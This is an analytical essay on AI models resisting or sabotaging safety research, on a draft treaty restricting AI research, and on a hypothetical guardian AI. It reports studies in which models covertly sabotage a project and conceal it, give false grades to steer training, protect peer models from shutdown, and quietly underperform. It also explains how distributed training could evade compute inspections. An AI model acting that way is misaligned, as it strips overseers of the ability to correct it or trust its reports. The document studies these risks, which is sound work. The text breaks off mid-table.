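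Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one run it disabled the change, reported that everything had gone normally, and admitted the interference only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered covertly in one of its 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered covertly, but each blocked or altered the work without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, and told the team.

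These numbers are a poor guide to which company's models are safest. Two of the five researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and the team had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out sabotage, since a model that sabotaged 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing none. The scenario also gave Gemini a grievance by including a record of objections it had supposedly made. Gemini itself decided to act secretly, but the experiment does not show that it would have developed the objection on its own.

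In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other models to build experiments that might distress an AI subject, if AI systems can be distressed. Gemini showed almost no concern for the subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most. Without being asked, it gave the subject a way to leave in 29 per cent of experiments with impossible tasks, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.5. None of the models covertly sabotaged the research. On the two tasks that the researchers considered most valuable for safety, only Kimi K3 ever refused, about 1 per cent of the time.

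Anthropic has also reported a case from its own research, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In a controlled experiment, the company asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved the known methods but avoided inventing new ones, which staff discovered only three days later when they read its notebook. Mowshowitz thinks Claude had some reason to decline, because the results could be misused, but should have done so openly. This case falls between refusal and quiet sabotage. It is a reason to pay attention to the partly completed tasks in the institute's follow-up, even if most were ordinary failures.

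None of these studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is different from refusing or undermining safety research, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models behave better in every way.

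### Why a model might refuse

A model's refusal could come from over-cautious training, an objection to the research or self-preservation. "Objection" here means only that the model responds to what the research would do, which need not involve any feeling. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing only one feature of a task at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Prediction |
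|---|---|---|
| Over-cautious training | The wording of the request | Refusals depend on alarming words, even when the work is the same |
| Objection to the research | What the research would do | Refusals depend on the effect, even when the wording is nearly the same |
| Self-preservation | Which model the research would alter or replace | Refusals rise when the model's own future is at stake |

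A small experiment from 2025 supports the first explanation. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more on a harmless task* tested four models three times on the same 100 items. The models had to turn a harmful question into a safe one of similar length and technical level. Adding the words "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave incomplete or poorer answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the work.

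The purpose of the task was harmless with or without the phrase, so the models were probably reacting to the phrase itself. They may have learned to associate it with misuse because people trying to get past safeguards often claim to be researchers. However, each request also contained a harmful question, so the phrase may have mattered only in combination with that question. The experiment covered one task and models that are now old.

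Some of the institute's observations also suggest over-caution. Opus 4.5 Preview sometimes began to refuse, then reasoned that it was overthinking the implications and did the task. When the models worked alone, some gave in after two or three automatic reminders to continue, so their objections were presumably not firm.

Other evidence suggests that models object to the research itself. In the institute's first study, refusals depended mainly on the aim of the work. Cassel and colleagues named 66 models as the subject of an experiment and found that Claude Opus 4.8 voiced more concern about larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). A model that only avoided certain words would probably not distinguish between models by size, although Claude could be imitating human arguments about which AI systems might matter morally.

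Lynch and colleagues came closest to the experiment in the second row of the table, though they studied how models grade each other rather than whether they refuse. They showed AI judges transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When they told the judges that transcripts marked "non-compliant" would be used to train this behaviour out of future models, Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 74 per cent of the time. When they said instead that a "compliant" mark would discourage the behaviour, the error rates fell to 17 and 3 per cent.

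The transcripts had not changed, so the judges were responding to the effects their answers would have. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the errors, and many judges then declined to answer. Giving the judges an approved way to decline also reduced the errors, but under the original definition the Claude models still answered wrongly in 4 to 27 per cent of cases. A judge could have avoided taking part by declining every time, so those that answered falsely seem to have been trying to influence the training.

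Self-preservation is the least supported explanation of the refusals. Some theorists expect almost any goal to give a system a reason to avoid being changed or switched off. But in the institute's first study, the models refused research on another model about as often as research on themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because a model might treat the other one as its replacement. Open refusal is also a poor way for a model to protect itself, since it alerts the people who can retrain it.

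The motives can overlap. In some of its reasoning about the grades, Opus 4.8 referred to training "future versions of me", while elsewhere it objected to discouraging any AI from refusing harmful requests. A model may also protect other models. *Peer Preservation* (Potter et al., 2026), which Cassel and colleagues cite, found that all eight leading models tested acted to save another model from shutdown. To isolate self-preservation, researchers could compare how a model responds to a change to itself and to the same change to a rival company's model that could never replace it.

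Refusals fell between the institute's two studies. Anthropic may have corrected an over-cautious habit, or it may have trained the models to stop voicing an objection that still affects their work. Mythos Preview hardly ever refused the institute's tasks, yet it most often continued a sabotage and most often gave the false grade. These results come from different tests, but they are a reason not to treat a low refusal rate as proof that a model supports the research.

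### How much a suspicion of being tested matters

Models often suspect they are being tested. In the institute's first study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36 per cent of cases when it could reason before answering, and Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 17 per cent. In the follow-up, Opus 4.7 raised it noticeably more often than the other models, so the fact that it never continued sabotage is harder to interpret. All four models in that study could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to.

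Such suspicion can change what a model does. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such pattern in the summer of 2026. It covertly sabotaged the fictional project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

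The institute argues that when a task's subject makes a model suspect a test, this is less of a problem than it seems, because a real task on the same subject would make the model suspicious too. That is true as long as the model has no other way to tell whether the task is real. A model inside a company might see live systems or familiar colleagues that no simulation reproduces, and conclude that the work is real.

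This uncertainty matters most for the findings of no sabotage. If the 297 scenarios were a fair sample of real research, and a model behaved the same way in tests and in real work, finding no sabotage would put its true rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A company that gave the model 10,000 such tasks a day could still have nearly 100 of them sabotaged. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the results put no limit on how often it would sabotage real research.

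Audits have a similar limit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three and did not flag either of the two ordinary models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so the result mainly shows that Anthropic would probably notice a model that does little to hide its sabotage.

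Test awareness casts less doubt on the findings about refusal. A model that suspects a trap might refuse more often, which would exaggerate the rate, but the refusals in the institute's own work happened in ordinary use. Records of real use are also the best way to address doubts about staged tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 in which an AI system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. That is about one in 260, but the transcripts cover every kind of work, so the figure does not show how often models obstruct safety research.

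### The five questions applied

Most of the research that the models resisted would have limited what AI systems can do or changed their values without endangering the public. Anthropic's search for new ways to make a model misaligned is an exception, because a malicious developer could use the results. The experiments on AI distress raise a separate concern, that they might harm their subjects.

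Nobody gave these models authority to restrict anything. An open refusal therefore binds no one else, and the researcher can still persuade the model or go elsewhere. A model that quietly sabotages the work takes that authority for itself. In the Gemini scenario, Gemini overruled the people responsible after they had heard and rejected the objection. They could not contest its decision because they did not know about it.

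Other models or people could usually do the work that one model refused, as GPT-5's low refusal rate suggests. This will be harder if a company relies on a single family of models for most of its research, because all of its assistants could then refuse the same work.

The obstructed research was often defensive. A refusal delays such research, while successful sabotage leaves a team relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist. In the Gemini scenario, the team would have released a model that it wrongly believed it had changed. Direct questions about what the assistant had done prevented this, and a company could make such questions routine with little effort.

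A refusal lasts only until someone gets round it or the developer retrains the model. Retraining is a strong check while humans control the training data, but it weakens when AI judges help select that data. A judge that gives false grades could cause later models to keep the behaviour the developer was trying to remove.

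## A proposed treaty that bans research threatening its own verification

A model that sabotages safety research takes a power nobody gave it, but governments could create a similar power openly by treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

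The draft would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer and research that would "undermine verification of compliance with this Agreement". The second restriction is self-protective because it guards the inspectors' ability to detect cheating. The authors cite precedents, including secrecy orders and the old export controls on encryption, to show that governments can impose such restrictions, not that the results will be good.

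### Chip controls and research restrictions

One of the agreement's two main parts limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
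| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would have forbidden it. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in about a week but would take two years to reach the upper one.

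The other pillar restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the limits, better ways to make AI chips, and better ways to design them. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, is still allowed if it does not advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could still do controlled research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would be illegal, and governments could not fund, teach or publish it. The draft does not specify which work belongs in which class.

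### Why a fixed limit on computation would weaken

A fixed limit on computation restricts less as researchers learn to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would allow 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective computation after five years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one that had needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, which is nearly four times the estimated total for GPT-5.

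The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but it would also have to shrink the unmonitored clusters it allows. If efficiency tripled each year, the allowance of 16 chips would fall below one chip within three years. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers, which the paper describes as morally undesirable even if it is possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

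The threefold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and more recent estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, from the falling cost of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls, and forecast about twentyfold for the following year.

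Even a well-enforced ban would probably not stop progress completely. After corresponding with the draft's authors, Rahman (2026) assumed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that efficiency would still improve by 50 per cent a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Rahman's assumption with restrictions in force | 7.6× |
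| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 32× |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 243× |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 100,000× |
| 20× | MIRI's one-year forecast, if it held for five | 3.2 million× |

These calculations may be wrong to assume that efficiency would grow at the same rate under a fixed limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from two changes that help large models much more than small ones. For very small models, a decade of progress might have brought only a twentyfold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the improvement would have looked much smaller if computing budgets had not grown, and the agreement would stop that growth.

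Better training data may matter more than either change, though. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its estimate without much growth in training computation. The true five-year figure could therefore be far above or below 243. But even a twofold yearly gain would loosen the limit by a factor of 32 over five years, so the authors are right that chip controls alone would not hold for decades.

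### Training spread over many sites

Chip controls also depend on inspectors being able to find the chips. Developers normally train a large model in one place, because the chips must exchange enormous amounts of data. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone monitoring the power grid. DiLoCo, a family of training methods first published in 2023, greatly reduces the need for fast connections. In simplified form, it works as follows:

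1. Each site holds a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a number of steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites compress a record of how their copies have changed and send it over the internet.
4. They average the changes, update every copy and start again.

Rahman calculated that this could work over an ordinary internet connection, which is thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. Two sites with 16 H100s each, costing $1.6 million in total, could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit within about two years. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Each site would draw too little power to stand out, and its owner could disguise the encrypted traffic as ordinary household use. An inspector who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network.

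The larger figures are quite speculative. The biggest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so 10²⁴ is only about twice that, but 10²⁶ is about 200 times as much. Rahman also assumed that the evader would have enough good training data.

The draft already banned linking small clusters for a prohibited training run, but inspectors would have had little chance of catching anyone who did. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced that the draft would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use. MIRI estimated that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites.

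The correction does not affect Rahman's cheapest example. Each of its two sites would have sixteen H100s, with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it would still be within the limit. The coalition would have to find the sites by tracing chip sales, carrying out inspections or hearing from a whistleblower. The draft restricts research on distributed training as well as the training itself because each improvement would make hidden sites more useful.

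### Who would define restricted research

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. It would appoint a Director-General to run the technical body, which includes the Research Controls division. Every member state would have a representative in the division, which could redefine restricted research or move work from the controlled class to the prohibited one. Either Council member could veto a change. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General could make a change immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

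The veto would prevent overreach only if the American or Chinese government objected. Either government could also use it to preserve a definition that every other country thought too broad. Such categories can be very broad. For example, the 1971 list for screening American patents included inflatable boats.

Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, while each interviewee's own government watched for misconduct. The coalition could also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

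A researcher could ask the division to explain or change a definition, but the draft provides no appeal to anyone else. Only states can use the draft's dispute procedure, and the Executive Council decides the outcome. A country's own courts might hear a researcher's case, but the draft does not require them to.

A wrong decision could have severe consequences. If there were credible evidence that someone was doing restricted research to build superintelligence, a member state could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. The Council would review the action only afterwards.

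### How inspectors would check on researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help governments trust each other to obey such a ban. It leaves open which research the ban should cover.

| Purpose | Examples | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects (8 methods) | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, polygraphs, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace; polygraphs are unreliable |
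| Checking known organisations (12) | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software, approval of papers before publication | AI reviewers may make mistakes or be deceived; nobody can easily predict where research will lead |
| Checking how people use known chips (5) | Review of training code, scanning of what users ask AI models, lists of approved models | These methods do nothing about unknown chips |
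| Keeping dangerous tools from spreading (3) | Preventing the development or theft of AI systems that can do AI research | Companies probably cannot keep secrets from a well-resourced state |

The least intrusive methods, such as secure channels for whistleblowers, would hardly affect honest researchers. The most intrusive might require them to work in a secure room without personal devices, register their plans in advance and submit their results for approval.

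For companies that have declared their work, Scher favours having an AI reviewer check it and show a human inspector only suspicious cases. This would protect privacy, but the coalition would have to trust the reviewer. Scher warns that the reviewer might try to sabotage verification, much as Gemini interfered with a fictional research project in the summer of 2026.

Small experiments are harder to control. Researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. That is half of what the draft would let anyone keep unregistered, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more chips. If they used monitored chips, inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods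 in their code.

Secret data centres are the most serious problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research. A project could then do without the scarce human experts whom inspectors would interview and who might become whistleblowers. Scher is uncertain how well verification would work, and warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

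### Criticism and the search for flaws

The draft could be read to cover criticism of the inspections, even though a newspaper article that calls them useless is not a training method or a chip design. The four kinds of research it lists are examples, and the division can revise the definition. "Undermine" could mean helping someone evade inspection or weakening countries' confidence in it. On the second reading, an accurate report that inspectors miss small sites would fall under the definition.

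Searching for flaws is more clearly at risk. Developing a training method to evade the limits would be restricted research, even if the purpose was to warn the inspectors. Rahman's study is a borderline case. It introduced no new training method, but it combined published results into an estimate of what evasion would cost, and came with a free simulator for trying other arrangements. The division could reasonably allow the study as a test of the rules or prohibit it as a guide to breaking them, in which case Rahman could not publish it.

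The draft's protections do not quite cover this situation. It provides a secure system for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident, but a search for flaws is deliberate. It would give strong protection to whistleblowers who report violations, including asylum and release from confidentiality agreements. It is less clear whether it would protect people who report a weakness that nobody had exploited. The protection also applies only to reports to the coalition or a government, not to the public.

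Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the agreement to strengthen authoritarian rule. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company could build a superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, control by several countries and transparency as safeguards. If they are right about superintelligence, their comparison is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but it does not show that the agreement needs a clause broad enough to cover the people who test it.

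Rivalry between the two leading governments might be a better safeguard. Each would run its own checks and receive everything the technical body learned, and each would want to know how the other could cheat. The NSA, by contrast, never had to share its evidence with an equally powerful rival. But a government that discovered a flaw might hide it and use it for its own secret project.

MIRI's correction of April 2026 suggests a way to narrow the clause. Rahman tested whether the rules could be evaded, and the institute announced the weakness together with a partial repair. The agreement could explicitly permit such tests, provided that researchers reported any workable method of evasion to the technical body and an independent panel, then waited a fixed time before publishing. Some flaws may be impossible to repair, and publishing their details would help evaders indefinitely. The panel could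 withhold those details but still tell the public that the inspections had a serious gap, so that countries would not unknowingly rely on a system that its own inspectors knew did not work.

### The five questions applied

If the authors are right about superintelligence, research that makes it cheaper to build threatens the public directly. Research on distributed training mainly makes it harder for inspectors to see what others are doing, though a hidden project could be the dangerous one. Distributed training also has legitimate uses, such as linking data centres when no single site can get enough electricity. Evidence that the inspections don't work threatens the coalition's credibility, but keeping it secret would leave the public less safe unless someone fixed the fault.

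The body that coordinates the inspections would also decide which research undermines them. This conflict of interest is avoidable. Scher suggests that international judges could approve search warrants, and the same judges could hear appeals from researchers.

Much of what the clause would restrict is already public, including DiLoCo. A 2026 version of DiLoCo tolerates equipment failures and can combine different types of chip. The ban could still slow further work by making it a crime and discouraging investors. Scher informally guesses that total effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

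The technical body would lead research on better monitoring and could permit otherwise banned training for safety evaluations. Other safety research might suffer, because scientists learn how to control advanced AI partly by experimenting on it. They could still study existing models, but might learn less about the problems that more capable ones would cause.

The agreement has no end date. Countries would meet every three years to review it, but only the Executive Council could amend it. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI alignment, but the restrictions could delay that research. The condition is also in their commentary and not in the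 treaty's articles, so the treaty would not oblige Washington and Beijing to apply it.

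## An AI system with the power to halt research

The draft treaty would leave decisions about research to human officials. Governments might one day prefer to leave them to an AI system with orders to prevent catastrophes and the power to monitor laboratories and stop their work. Such a system is hypothetical, but in the early 2010s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something close to it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, summarises his "AI Nanny" as an AI with surveillance and policing powers to keep humanity safe from itself. Goertzel's design included a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten the system's ability to carry out its other goals, so the system would enforce a restriction that protects itself.

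### Attacks, oversight and replacement

A guardian might have reason to stop research on attacks against it. A way to blind its monitoring would help anyone trying to build a weapon in secret, so publishing a working attack could endanger the public, much as publishing a fast attack on a bank's cipher would. But flaws go unfixed if nobody looks for them, so approved teams should be free to search for them, on terms like those suited to testing the treaty's inspections. The teams should report to a human body as well as to the guardian's engineers.

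Oversight research on a guardian would include examining its internal workings, testing whether it is honest, and building an off switch that it cannot disable. Some of this research would also help attackers. For example, a tool that shows what the guardian notices would also reveal what it misses. The guardian could therefore describe almost any oversight project as preparation for an attack. If it could stop projects for that reason, people would have no way to check whether its other decisions were sound.

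Research on a replacement is the hardest to judge. An adequate replacement would have to be about as powerful as the guardian, and building one might be the sort of project the guardian was meant to prevent. A bad successor could also be impossible to remove. But if the guardian can veto every successor, its designers' mistakes may become permanent. People could let researchers develop a successor in isolation and decide separately whether to put it in charge. The guardian's warnings would be useful evidence, but the guardian has too much at stake to make that decision itself.

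### The vulnerable world argument

The case for a guardian draws on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though he did not propose a guardian himself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, which he attributes to luck. Nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to make, but physicists could not have known in advance that there was no easy method anyone could use, such as passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

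Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what the law forbids.
2. No global body can reliably settle the most serious conflicts of interest between states.
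3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Ordinary restrictions on research would not contain the easy bomb. Its discoverer could persuade colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the idea. If the government closed physics departments, students would wonder why and some would work it out, as Flerov did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. Punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon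 whatever the penalty.

He concludes that only very effective policing, combined with strong global governance, could protect the world against most dangers of this kind. As an example of such policing, he imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and refers suspicious behaviour to human officers, who decide what to do. At about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

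A guardian would also do the officers' work. Bostrom's remarks on timing give the best reason for this. A dangerous result might become public with only hours or days left to prevent its use, and officials could not explain the emergency without spreading the knowledge. An AI system could act immediately and keep the details secret, but that speed and secrecy would make its mistakes hard to catch.

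The argument also supports only a limited power, which Bostrom says is the ability to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly rejects. That covers building a bomb that destroys cities, but not testing whether the guardian is honest. He also thinks stopping research in general would itself be a catastrophe, though it can make sense to avoid particularly dangerous directions, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and to develop defences before the weapons they defend against.

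Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could be a single point of failure, and that a surveillance system built for emergencies would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control of it. One safeguard he suggests is a system that works only when several independent parties give permission. He does not judge overall whether his remedies are worth their risks. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

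### Why a guardian might protect itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and their goals unless their designers explicitly counteract this. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would try to stop people from switching it off, because it could then play no more games. It would also resist changes to its goal, because a later version with a different goal would play less chess. It would treat any barriers its designers put in its way as problems to solve.

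Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that many different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and gathering resources. This applies even if the guardian's goal is entirely good. The guardian can't prevent pandemics once people switch it off or replace it, and it may prevent fewer if researchers alter its goals. It would therefore have some reason to halt research into all three changes, even if it didn't care about its own survival.

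Philosophers disagree about how strong this tendency is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would be biased towards preserving its desires, but not towards preserving itself. Clark replies that randomly chosen goals are irrelevant, because if a particular goal takes time and needs the system to keep working, shutdown makes success less likely. This reply applies well to a guardian, whose task never ends. However, Clark concedes that the argument establishes only a tendency to avoid shutdown and does not predict how much a system would do to avoid it.

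Mathematical results also support the idea, with conditions. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Turner has since warned against assuming that trained systems behave like the optimal agents in such proofs. Real models have sometimes interfered with research they objected to, though in situations that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour. A guardian's designers should therefore expect some pressure towards self-protection and not rely on good intentions to remove it.

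### What the guardian's decisions reveal

Since an honest guardian and a self-serving one would both halt research, a halt says little about which kind people have. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how little. Suppose that people initially put the chance that the guardian is trustworthy at 0.8. A trustworthy guardian would probably halt some research, because some research is dangerous, so give that a probability of 0.9. An untrustworthy one would do so with probability 0.95. After seeing a halt, the chance that the guardian is trustworthy is

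(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.72 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.79.

The halt has barely changed the estimate. These inputs are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both kinds of guardian are about equally likely to take the same action.

The guardian's treatment of independent oversight research could reveal much more about whether it is trustworthy. Suppose a trustworthy guardian would permit such research with probability 0.8, because it might occasionally have good reasons to refuse, and an untrustworthy one would permit it with probability 0.1. If the guardian permits the research, the chance that it is trustworthy rises from 0.8 to 0.64 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.97. If it refuses, the chance falls to 0.16 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.47, so a single refusal would make the guardian slightly more likely to be untrustworthy than trustworthy.

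An untrustworthy guardian could make the same calculation. If it knows that people will take permission as a sign of honesty, it has a reason to permit research, especially studies it expects to pass. The table shows how this affects the evidence. Each case starts from 0.8 and leaves the trustworthy guardian's behaviour unchanged.

| Chance that an untrustworthy guardian permits the research | Trustworthy, if it permits | Trustworthy, if it refuses |
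|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

If honest and dishonest guardians permit the research equally often, permission is no evidence of whether a guardian is honest. If dishonest guardians permit it more often, permission is slight evidence that the guardian is dishonest.

The research itself can still be informative if the guardian cannot control it. Suppose that trustworthy and untrustworthy guardians always allow a study, and that the study has an even chance of exposing an untrustworthy guardian and never wrongly implicates a trustworthy one. A clean result would raise the estimated probability that the guardian is trustworthy from 0.8 to 0.89. Three clean results would raise it to 0.97 if the studies were independent, meaning that a guardian that fooled one team would be no more likely to fool the next. Independence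 is hard to achieve when every team uses similar methods. Outsiders would at least have to choose the studies without warning the guardian and publish their conclusions without its consent.

Even a 0.97 probability that the guardian is trustworthy leaves about a one in 33 chance that it isn't. People might accept that risk for a system they could switch off next week, but it is a large risk for one they could never remove.

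### When a guardian would accept a veto

A guardian might leave its off switch alone if it thought the people holding the switch could correct its mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when this would happen. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a proposed action is good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or describe the action and let her decide. If she is fully rational and knows what she wants, letting her decide is never worse than acting at once, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, which is what the robot wants too.

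Suppose that the action is a permanent halt to some line of research, and that the guardian considers it worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If a faultless human can veto the halt, the bad outcomes become zero and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

People make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the chance that the human gets the decision wrong, whether by stopping a good halt or by allowing a bad one. The value of deferring is then

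0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 when *e* is below 0.4, so a guardian with these beliefs should defer to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time.

The limit of 0.4 is also the chance that the guardian is wrong. When the possible gains and losses are equal, a guardian that favours an action should defer to a human only if the human is less likely to err than the guardian is. A guardian that is 99 per cent sure would defer only to people who err less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. An off switch would be a bad idea there because the car knows what it should do and the child does not. A guardian might come to believe, perhaps correctly, that its overseers are as unfit to overrule it as the toddler is to overrule the car.

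*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly found that when people reason imperfectly, an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But designers cannot simply make a guardian as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too little confidence makes a system ineffective, even though too much makes it hard to correct. They also assumed that human errors are rarer when the stakes are high, which favours deference to people on the most important decisions.

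*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies further assumptions that might fail. In the original game, the robot expects to learn from the human's answer and to update its beliefs perfectly. Perfect updating takes too much computation for any realistic system, and a system that knows it may update badly can sometimes rationally refuse information. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can sometimes do the same, because the evidence might mislead it. This result is awkward because people would probably want a guardian to have this kind of caution.

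The human's answer may also reach the system distorted. Neth adapts an example of Stuart Russell's in which an AI assistant is 90 per cent sure that its user wants an expensive hotel. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If the assistant misheard the answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking immediately would be better.

A guardian would usually know things that its overseers did not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues show that an AI in this position may bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goals. In one example, a computer runs one of two versions of its operating system, and an AI has written code that works properly with only one of them. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely. The human sees only which version the computer runs,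 and the AI sees only which version its code works with.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
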